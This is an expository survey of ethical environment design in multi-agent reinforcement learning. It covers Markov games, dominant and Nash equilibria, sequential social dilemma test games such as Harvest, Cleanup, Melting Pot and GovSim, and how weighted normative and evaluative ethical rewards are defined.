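# Designing Multi-Agent Environments Whose Equilibria Are Ethical

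## What the designer controls and what the agents choose

Ethical environment design is a technique from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. Each agent pursues its own reward, and the behaviour that earns each agent the most can be bad for the group. An environment designer, who can change the agents' rewards but not the agents themselves, tries to fix this by adding a second reward for ethical conduct. If the designer sets that reward well, an agent that maximises its total reward will behave ethically. The technique takes its idea of a stable outcome from game theory and its split between designer and participants from economics.

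*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) gives a small example in which two agents move around a grid of twelve cells, three of which grow apples. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, and the quicker agent gets the apple when both step onto it. Either agent can put an apple into a donation box or take one out. The researchers first trained the pair on individual reward alone, which is what an agent earns for its own goal. An agent gained a point for each apple, lost a point for each step it spent below ten, and lost a point for each apple it gave away. In 60% of the test runs the slower agent finished with fewer than ten apples, and the donation box was empty at the end of every run. The two agents together held about 43 apples on average, more than twice what they needed, so scarcity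 does not explain the slower agent's shortfall.

The learning did not fail either. The quick agent loses a point when it donates and gains nothing, because its reward does not depend on the slow agent's survival. When the researchers changed the reward so that donating was worthwhile, the same kind of learner used the box and both agents survived.

### Markov games, best responses and equilibria

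The standard model for such a setting is the Markov game. Several agents act at once, the state of the world changes depending on their combined actions and often on chance, and each agent receives its own reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the model to a 1994 paper by Littman and describes it as an extension of the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent acting over time.

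A Markov game with n agents has a set of states S, a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, a transition function T and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent. T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) is the probability that the state moves from s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₙ. Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) is the reward agent i receives for that transition. In the apple game, the state records where the agents stand, how many apples each holds, how many are in the box and which cells have fruit. One agent's reward can depend on another's action, as when both reach for the same apple.

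An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state. Agent i's policy is πᵢ, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

To compare policies, an agent needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The discounted value supplies it. It is the expected sum of the agent's future rewards, where each further step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the step before:

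Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here play starts in state s, rₜ is agent i's reward after t further steps, and γ is between 0 and 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set γ to 0.8 in the apple game, so a reward ten steps away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The value depends on π₋ᵢ, so we can evaluate one agent's policy only after fixing how the others behave.

Once the others' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary one-agent problem. A best response is a policy that earns it the most in that problem. In symbols, πᵢ* is a best response to π₋ᵢ if no alternative πᵢ has a higher value in any state:

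Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) for every πᵢ and every s

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The condition now has stars on both sides, because the others are playing their equilibrium policies too:

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*; s) for every agent i, every πᵢ and every s

A dominant policy is a best response whatever the others do. The star on π₋ᵢ disappears again, and the inequality has to hold for all the policies the others might follow:

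Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) for every πᵢ, every π₋ᵢ and every s

If the inequality is strict wherever the two policies act differently, the policy is strictly dominant, and no other policy ties with it. When every agent has a dominant policy, those policies together form a dominant equilibrium. Every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not dominant.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas

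The smallest Markov games have one state and last one step, so an agent's value is its payoff. Game A and Game B are games of this kind in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff, and the second is agent 2's.

| Game A | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

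| Game B | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Game A, if agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. In Game B, it is better by 1 (4 against 3) and by 2 (2 against 0). The payoffs are symmetric, so the same holds for agent 2. Defecting is strictly dominant in both games, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent gets 1 in Game A and 2 in Game B, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

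In Game A, an agent gains most from defecting when the other agent cooperates. In Game B, it gains most from defecting when the other agent also defects, because cooperating would then leave it with nothing. To make cooperation dominant, a designer has to outweigh the gain from defecting in both cases, and the harder case differs between the games.

Dominance is much harder to achieve when a game repeats and agents can react to earlier moves. Suppose the agents play Game A repeatedly with γ = 0.8, and the state records earlier moves. Suppose also that agent 2 cooperates until agent 1 first defects, then always defects. Constant defection earns agent 1 a total of 5 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 9, while constant cooperation earns 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + … = 15. Constant defection is therefore no longer dominant, because it does worse than constant cooperation against this opponent. It is still a best response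 to an agent that always defects, so mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium.

### Changing the rewards and leaving the agents alone

In the setting of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the designer can change only the rewards, not the states, the actions or the rules by which one state follows another. If the apple game had no donation box, rewarding donations could not make agents donate. Other researchers do alter the environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, reconfigure its states so that an agent can more easily avoid harmful side effects. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call that approach promising, but expect it to get harder as environments grow more complex.

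The designer does not control the agents' preferences or learning algorithms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take this assumption from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own ends bring about the outcome the rule-writer wants. An auctioneer cannot make the bidders care less about money, but she can decide who pays what. Similarly, the designer leaves each learning algorithm to maximise whatever reward it receives, and changes which actions earn that reward.

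One could instead build agents that handle ethics themselves. Each agent would receive its individual and ethical rewards separately and use a lexicographic algorithm, which maximises the ethical reward first and uses the individual reward only to break ties between policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that learning with two objectives is harder than learning with one. They also object that each agent comes with its own algorithm, so nobody can guarantee that it will be lexicographic or that it will rank the two rewards in the right order.

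Lexicographic learners were also tested in the apple game. With the ethical reward ranked first, both agents survived, though the quick agent ended with about five fewer apples than when it was trained in the designed environment. With the individual reward ranked first, the agents ignored the box and the slow agent fell short again. One game with two agents is little evidence of how lexicographic learners do in general, but it shows that when the two rewards stay separate, the outcome can depend on how the agents rank them, which the designer does not control.

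Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) argue in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* that an agent cannot rank the two rewards if it receives them only as one merged number. They have in mind environments that third parties will use, with learning algorithms and priorities unknown to the designer. Merging the rewards also means that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent in the designed environment, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

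This protection is limited, however, because a third party that trains its own agents may also be able to compute its own reward. If it can see how many apples an agent holds, for example, it could reward apples alone and ignore the designer's reward. So the argument is strongest where agents cannot get the reward elsewhere, as with a payment from a platform's operator, and weaker where simulator code that others can edit computes the reward.

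Several earlier researchers had already combined individual and ethical rewards in a weighted sum, but they tuned the numbers by hand and had no proof that ethical behaviour would be in the agents' interest. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call this hand-tuning agent-centred and reserve the term "environment-centred" for methods that automate the design. Mayoral-Macau's *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* describes the change to environment-centred methods as a move away from modifying the agents.

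### Why a Nash equilibrium is a weak target

If a designer makes good conduct a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by misbehaving alone as long as the others behave well. Agents that learn from scratch, however, do not start out among others who behave well.

Suppose the designer of Game B lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 2 and changes nothing else. Mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, because against a cooperator, cooperating now pays 3 and defecting pays 2. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because against a defector, cooperating still pays 0 and defecting still pays 2. Cooperating is the better choice only if the other agent cooperates with a probability above two thirds. If two learning agents begin by acting at random, each cooperates half the time, so cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2. Both agents therefore learn to defect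 first, and they will probably never reach the good equilibrium the designer created.

An agent can learn a dominant policy without considering the policies of the others, which is why Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues make dominance their target. As the others learn, their policies change, and so does the single-agent problem that each agent faces, but the dominant policy remains the best answer. Each agent can therefore run its own copy of a single-agent method such as Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each state.

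This does not prove that every learner will learn the intended policy. Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that separate single-agent learners have no guarantee of converging in general Markov games, and claim only that convergence is more likely when a dominant equilibrium exists. If the intended policy is dominant but not strictly so, an agent may also settle on a different policy that gives the same return. The same researchers think it hardly realistic, in large environments, to assume that each agent has a policy that is optimal regardless of what the others do.

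### From one agent to many

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2021) deals with a single agent. It proves that whenever ethical behaviour is possible, some ethical weight (the number that multiplies the ethical reward before the designer adds it to the individual reward) makes every optimal policy ethical, and it gives an algorithm for finding that weight. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, which Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez presented at a workshop in May 2022, extends the method to several agents and requires every Nash equilibrium of the designed game to be ethical. The 2023 journal version, which contains the apple game, instead requires at least one dominant equilibrium that is ethical. Both versions rely on exact computation,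 which is feasible only in small games; the apple game had 18,432 states even after simplification. In 2024 Mayoral Macau and colleagues used deep learning, in which neural networks approximate the policies. They required only an approximate Nash equilibrium that is approximately ethical, and in return could handle the full-size map and up to five agents. The 2025 version by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues handles games of more than 10⁶⁴ states and formally requires at least one Nash equilibrium of the designed game to be ethical, whether or not it is dominant.

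## Choosing a test game: gathering, harvesting and cleaning up

A designer can test an ethical reward only in a game where agents behave badly without it. If selfish agents already cooperate, their good conduct after training isn't evidence that the reward worked. Designers often use sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games where each agent benefits from a selfish policy but all the agents end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The game also determines which moral problem the designer is working on. Teaching agents to hold back from a shared resource requires a different ethical reward than teaching them to do some of the unrewarded work.

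### Greed and fear

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built the concept up from one-shot games like Game A and Game B. They write R for the payoff when both agents cooperate, P for the payoff when both defect, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being the one exploited. The game is a social dilemma if all four of these conditions hold:

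- R > P: both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: an agent prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both: an agent has some reason to defect.

The third condition is the least obvious. If the reward for exploiting in Game A were 7 instead of 5, two agents who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they each get from cooperating.

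The fourth condition contains two motives. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting when the other agent defects too. In Game A, greed is 2 and fear is 1, and these values are swapped in Game B.

Some dilemmas have only one of the two motives, greed and fear. In Chicken, with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better to cooperate with a defector. In Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent defects only because it expects the other to defect. Removing one motive can turn one dilemma into another. The earlier change to Game B lowered the payoff for exploiting from 4 to 2, which cut greed from 1 to −1 but left fear at 2, so the game became a kind of Stag Hunt.

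### Cooperation as a policy

Cooperating is a single action in a one-shot game, but in a game that lasts a thousand steps no single action amounts to cooperation, since an agent walking towards an apple may be harvesting carefully or racing to strip the tree. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies, defining one set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones for a Markov game. R is the discounted value each agent gets when both follow cooperative policies, and P is the value when both defect. T is the value of a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and S is the value of a cooperative policy against a defecting one. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the four conditions in at least some states.

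The researchers sort the policies using a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs. A policy below the lower cut-off counts as cooperative, one above the upper cut-off counts as defecting, and anything in between gets no label. They then play sampled policies against each other and average the rewards to estimate the four payoffs. The result therefore depends on the policies they sampled and the measure they chose.

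For groups of more than two, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the four payoffs with two curves. In slightly simplified notation, C(k) is the average payoff of a cooperator when k of the other agents cooperate, and D(k) is the average payoff of a defector in the same situation. A game with N agents is a social dilemma if:

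- C(N−1) > D(0): universal cooperation beats universal defection.
- C(N−1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two agents, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P, and the conditions match the earlier ones except that 2R > T + S is no longer required. A plot of the two curves is called a Schelling diagram, after Thomas Schelling, who used such plots to study choices that affect other people. Wherever D lies above C, an agent gains by defecting.

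### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering as one of their two examples. Two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a fixed number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition for a while.

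The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps and varied the two delays. Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents had no motive to attack. In most settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma, the estimated payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear came from the risk of being the only one who did not fire, which is worse than mutual aggression because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples.

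The moral problem in Gathering is restraint towards the other agent. A designer has to check that the chosen settings create this dilemma, since the same rules can be harmless when apples are plentiful. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more, and the researchers' explanation was that aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, their hunting game, larger networks made agents more cooperative because hunting together was the harder skill. A test with weak learners could therefore underestimate the conflict in Gathering.

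Under the 2017 rules of Gathering, each apple returns after its delay and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, however many apples are left. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose 2023 game with a donation box is a variant of Gathering, instead write that apples in the original kept growing only while at least one was left, and that the game ended when none remained.

A similar rule appears in another game from the same year, the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Once agents have eaten every apple in an area, that area stays bare for the rest of the episode. But the rule applies to each area separately, and the episode continues. *Position: Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also credits the rule to Perolat and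 colleagues.

The names may explain the confusion, since *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) calls the Perolat game "Gathering". The mistake does not affect the results of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. In their game, an empty apple cell with no agent on it has a 5% chance of refilling at each step, regardless of how many apples remain elsewhere.

### The commons game and its measures

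In the commons game, the chance that an apple grows back in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its spot. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. Taking the last apple in an area earns a point, but no more apples will grow there. An agent on its own has good reason to leave that apple, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent did learn to harvest sustainably. When there are other agents, one that leaves the last apple may lose it to another. Agents can also fire a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps with one hit.

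Individual rewards give a poor picture of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. Take N agents and an episode of L steps. Gᵢ is the sum of agent i's rewards over the episode, tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward, and E[…] is the average over episodes:

- total reward = E[ (G₁ + … + G_N) / L ]
- equality = 1 − (sum of |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × (G₁ + … + G_N))
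- sustainability = E[ (t₁ + … + t_N) / N ]
- peace = E[ N × L − steps that agents spend removed from the game ] / L

Suppose two agents end with 30 and 10 apples. The differences add up to 40, because the formula counts each pair twice, and equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent had all 40 apples, equality would be 0.5. With N agents and no negative rewards, the lowest possible value is 1/N. Equality doesn't measure how many apples the group collects, so a group in which every agent starves with one apple scores 1, the maximum.

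In an episode of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 if agents collect at a steady pace throughout, and about 250 if they strip the map at a steady pace by step 500. Peace equals N when nobody fires. With twelve agents, removing agents forty times for 25 steps each would lower it from 12 to 11.

Early in training, the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they met, and total reward was close to its peak. After about 900 episodes, they harvested efficiently enough to empty the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. Total reward recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents learned to fire at each other. Each hit removed an agent from the game for 25 steps, and with fewer agents harvesting, the apples had time to grow back. Total reward and sustainability ended slightly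 above their starting levels, but peace declined. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

A designer who tracked only total reward and sustainability would count that recovery as a success, even though the agents achieved it by attacking one another. A Schelling diagram from late in training shows that an agent got more reward by firing than by not firing, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group did best when seven agents did not fire.

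The commons game tests whether agents restrain their use of a shared stock, and it can also test how they share it. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it took over a territory, kept the apples there healthy and earned more than the others, who depleted the apples on the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire, inequality was greatest on maps where walls made a region easy to defend. On one map with unequal regions, the first agent to learn to keep others out held its advantage for the rest of training.

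### Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues paired a commons game with a public goods game, in which agents must give up reward to supply something that everyone uses. Both games have five agents. In the commons game, Harvest, apple regrowth still depends on how many apples are nearby, but a hit from the beam now fines the target 50 points and takes 1 point from the shooter.

In Cleanup, the apples depend on an aquifer that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody earns anything until some agent leaves the apple field and cleans. The supplement could mislead anyone who rebuilds the game. It gives the chance of an apple growing as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. If x is the share of the river under waste, apples would grow faster in a dirtier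 river, which contradicts the main text.

Harvest poses a problem of restraint, because agents have to leave apples they could take, and a penalty for taking the last apple in a patch would address this directly. In Cleanup the problem is contribution. Cleaning the river benefits the other agents but earns the cleaner nothing, so the designer has to reward it. Not every agent needs to clean, however. In the groups that solved Cleanup, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite the game as an example of one where a few agents can fulfil a shared ethical aim. An ethical reward that encouraged every agent to clean all the time could draw more agents away from the apples than are needed to clean the river.

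To show that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to produce cooperators and defectors artificially. In Harvest they barred some agents from gathering where apples were sparse. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The groups that did better had a reward term that penalized inequality. A later section compares this with other prosocial methods.

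For Cleanup, the researchers added a measure of contribution, which is the number of waste cells that agents clean. They also used the equality formula, which works badly when fines make returns negative. For example, if one agent ends with 10 points and another with −5, the formula gives −0.5.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) combines versions of these games with others in a suite of 21 game worlds and more than 80 test scenarios, many of which place trained agents among unfamiliar partners. The suite's version of Clean Up has seven agents, and a hit removes an agent for 50 steps instead of fining it. Commons Harvest has three maps. On the Open map, sixteen agents share apples that no agent can defend. On the Closed map, a single agent can defend a room full of apples, and on the Partnership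 map it takes two. The Open map is a better test of restraint than the Closed map, where selfish agents can save the apples by keeping everyone else out.

The suite also changed the regrowth rates. The three commons games look alike but differ in how quickly a thinned-out patch recovers:

| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues, commons game | Hughes and colleagues, Harvest | Leibo and colleagues, Commons Harvest |
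|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

When only one apple is nearby, an apple takes 100 steps on average to regrow in an empty spot in the first game, 200 in Harvest and 1,000 in Melting Pot, the length of a whole episode. Overharvesting is therefore much harder to undo in Melting Pot, and a designer cannot assume that a reward tuned on one version will work on another.

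When calculating equality, Melting Pot counts negative returns as zero. This keeps the measure within its normal range but hides how badly the worst-off agents did. Melting Pot gives the measure's lowest value as 0, but the formula gives 1/N for N agents, which is close to 0 only in large groups.

The baseline agents trained for a billion steps on each game, some on their own reward and some on a reward shared with the group. In Clean Up, only the shared-reward agents did significantly better than random agents. But across the whole suite, they did worse than those trained on their own reward. One reason was that they had only learned how to cooperate with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them in the test scenarios.

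### The games since 2025

The 2017 and 2018 findings describe what early deep learning agents did, but researchers still use the games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Clean Up, Commons Harvest and several other dilemmas to run on graphics processors. On a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card, training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's earlier baselines. This helps designers who must retrain the agents after every change to the reward.

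Guo and colleagues check their games with Schelling diagrams. They also count cooperative behaviour in each game, because rewards alone do not fully capture how agents behave. For example, they count the water tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest.

Their suite also includes games about giving. In Mushrooms, eating a blue mushroom rewards every agent except the one that ate it. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another, so the group does best if agents trust each other to give. In Gathering and Harvest, by contrast, an agent can share only by leaving apples for others.

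*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a commons game in which large language models play, for instance, fishermen who share a lake. Each month the agents choose their catches simultaneously and then talk freely. The key quantity is the sustainability threshold, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes as the most the group can take this month without depleting next month's stock. If a lake holds at most 100 fish and the fish left after each catch double, the group can safely take 50 from a full lake. In the 2024 experiments, all but the strongest models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success. Those models are now old, so the figures are best treated as a starting point.

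GovSim was still in use in 2026, when *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* ran it with teams of three and five agents. All the agents in a team used the same model. The paper kept GovSim's original five measures: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents also govern the commons themselves. In the "thinking" condition of one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest efficiency, 62%, with 1.4 survivors on average, while GPT-5.4 Nano had 42% and 1.6 survivors. The margins of error on the survivor counts were larger than 1, so we can't tell which model is better at keeping agents alive. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the lowest inequality of the eight models in that condition, even though it had no survivors and lasted fewer than three rounds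 on average. As with the equality formula, a low inequality score can accompany disaster. The models were small or no longer the newest, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

GovSim is a less direct test of an ethical reward than the games for learning agents. Melting Pot agents start without knowing the rules and learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, so their behaviour shows what the rewards lead agents to do. GovSim agents start with a written explanation of the rules, and their choices depend on how a language model responds to it. A designer could describe a different payoff, but an ethical weight requires the agent to treat that payoff as its goal, and the model might not do so.

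## Writing the ethical reward and defining the target behaviour

When selfish agents behave badly in a game, the designer needs to score some actions as wrong and others as good. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen these scores and that they cover all the ethical knowledge the game requires. Their method fixes the form of the ethical reward, defines ethical behaviour in terms of it, and looks for a weight on that reward that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best choice. The method cannot detect a mistaken reward. If a designer rewards harmful actions, agents will learn them just as reliably, so the researchers want an ethics expert to oversee any real application.

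### A penalty for wrongs and a payment for good deeds

In the 2023 model, each agent i has two rewards. The individual reward R⁰ᵢ is an ordinary Markov-game reward. The ethical reward is narrower. It depends only on the state s and on agent i's own action aᵢ, and it is the sum of two parts:

- The normative reward Rᴺᵢ(s, aᵢ) is zero or negative. It penalises an agent for violating a moral requirement, for example by taking donations when it is wealthy.
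- The evaluative reward Rᴱᵢ(s, aᵢ) is zero or positive. It pays an agent for a praiseworthy action, such as rescuing someone who is drowning.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use a normative reward for prohibited actions and neglected obligations, and an evaluative reward for actions that are good but not mandatory. This distinction comes from moral philosophy. A penalty for taking the last apple in a Harvest patch is normative, while a reward for cleaning the river in Cleanup is evaluative. A designer could instead treat cleaning as a duty and penalise agents who never do it.

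The researchers impose two conditions on these rewards. The first, equal treatment, gives every agent the same normative and evaluative rewards for the same actions. "The same actions" has to mean the same actions in the same circumstances, because taking a donation is wrong for a wealthy agent and acceptable for a needy one, even when both are in the same game at the same time. The condition gives all agents a shared ethical goal and a single standard of praise and blame.

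The other condition is that no action can be both rewarded and punished in the same state, so Rᴺᵢ(s, aᵢ) × Rᴱᵢ(s, aᵢ) = 0 for every agent, state and action.

### Why the two parts stay separate

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) uses two separate ethical rewards because an agent with a single one could make up for disregarding some of its duties by collecting praise for good deeds.

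Suppose an agent has no apples, but can steal one and give it to a third agent. The reward is −1 for stealing and 0.7 for giving. Ignoring discounting, the total is −0.3, so the agent does better to leave the apple alone. If the reward for giving were 1.5 instead, the total would be 0.5, and an agent that maximised the sum would steal. The rule against contradiction doesn't prevent this, because stealing and giving are two different actions.

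Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore call a policy ethical only if it does as well as possible on each part separately. The theft example has no ethical policy, because never stealing is best for the normative part and stealing in order to give is best for the evaluative part. The designer then has to change the rewards or decide which part matters more.

If some policy maximises both parts, then the policies that maximise their sum are exactly those that maximise both. The agents can then learn from the sum alone, and the designer can use the separate parts as a check. The researchers also prove that she can multiply each part by its own positive number without changing which policies are ethical, so she doesn't have to decide how many gifts make up for one theft.

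This freedom disappears when the two parts conflict, as in the theft example, where raising the reward for the gift from 0.7 to 1.5 changes what the agent does. The donation-box game allows similar behaviour, because an agent with plenty of apples can take one out of the box and donate it again.

Later papers relax the requirement. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues keep both parts in their approximate embedding, but judge ethical behaviour by the sum of the two. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses a single ethical reward that can be positive or negative. Judging by the sum always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the size of the numbers. For example, with a reward of 1.5 for the gift, the thief would count as ethical.

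### Rewards for an agent's own actions

Each agent's ethical reward depends only on the state and its own action, so the designer doesn't have to work out who deserves credit for a joint result, and no agent loses ethical reward because another misbehaved in the same step. Dominance is also easier to achieve, because an action in a given state earns the same ethical reward whatever the others do.

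The other agents still matter over time, because their actions change the state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the example of several agents passing a shallow pond when a child falls in. If the designer rewards agents for going in while the child is in the water, the reward stops once the child is safe, and agents who arrive later neither gain nor lose. But if two agents go in at the same moment, both earn the reward for a rescue that needed only one of them.

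The reward works less well when a good outcome requires several agents. Suppose that rescuing the child requires launching a boat, which two agents must push at the same time. The designer can reward each agent for pushing, but then an agent that pushes alone earns its reward without launching the boat. If the state shows that one agent is already at the boat, she can reward a second agent for joining the first. She cannot make either reward depend on whether the other agent pushes in the same step.

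The same limit applies to wrongs that depend on what the other agent does. In Game A, a designer might think defection is wrong only against a cooperator. She can't write a reward that makes this distinction in a one-shot game, because it would depend on the other agent's simultaneous choice, so she has to penalise all defection or none. If the game repeats and the state records the last move, she can penalise an agent for defecting after the other has cooperated.

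Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that ethical frameworks that judge actions by their consequences are particularly suitable for designing the ethical reward. However, the reward does not depend on the next state, so the designer can reward actions only for their expected consequences. The model also excludes moral values that the designer cannot break down into prohibitions, obligations and recommendations for individual actions.

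### Ethical first, individual second

For agent i, the individual, normative and evaluative rewards have discounted values V⁰ᵢ, Vᴺᵢ and Vᴱᵢ, respectively. All three depend on the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, so the definitions start with those policies fixed.

- An ethical policy for agent i, given π₋ᵢ, has the highest possible Vᴺᵢ and also the highest possible Vᴱᵢ.
- A best-ethical policy has the highest V⁰ᵢ among the ethical policies.
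- An ethical equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is ethical, given the others' policies.
- A best-ethical equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is best-ethical, given the others' policies.

Suppose the other agents' policies are fixed and one agent can choose among five policies:

| Policy | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value |
|---|---|---|---|
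| Breaks rules, helps nobody | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| Breaks one rule, helps others | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| Keeps the rules, helps nobody | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the rules, helps others, works efficiently | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Keeps the rules, helps others, wastes time | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The highest normative value is 0 and the highest evaluative value is 3. Only the last two policies reach both, so only they are ethical. The efficient one is best-ethical because it earns 7 rather than 5. It earns 5 points less than the most selfish policy, but it would still be best-ethical if the selfish policy earned 12,000, because individual reward only decides between policies that are equally ethical.

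The 2021 paper describes an ethical policy as one that follows all the norms and is otherwise as praiseworthy as possible. That description fits games in which an agent can avoid every violation. In other games, the paper's formal definition selects a policy with the smallest discounted sum of penalties. Suppose γ = 0.8 and an agent must either break one norm now, for a penalty of 1, or break one norm in each of the next two steps, for a discounted penalty of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The ethical policy is to break the norm now.

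Someone who thinks a duty forbids an act outright would object to this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* makes the related point that designers who use rewards to teach ethics tend to end up with a consequentialist view, in which only the results of actions make them right or wrong.

### The design problem

The designer now has a game M with two rewards per agent and a definition of the behaviour she wants. She builds a new game, M*, with the same states, actions and transitions and one reward per agent:

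R⁰ᵢ + w × (Rᴺᵢ + Rᴱᵢ)

The designer needs to find an ethical weight w > 0 such that at least one dominant equilibrium of M* is a best-ethical equilibrium of M. A later section covers when such a weight exists.

The individual reward keeps a weight of 1 because only the ratio between the two weights affects which policy is best. A weighted sum also lets the designer apply the weight at every step, since the weighted sum of an agent's values equals the value of the weighted sum of its rewards. Most non-linear formulas lack this property.

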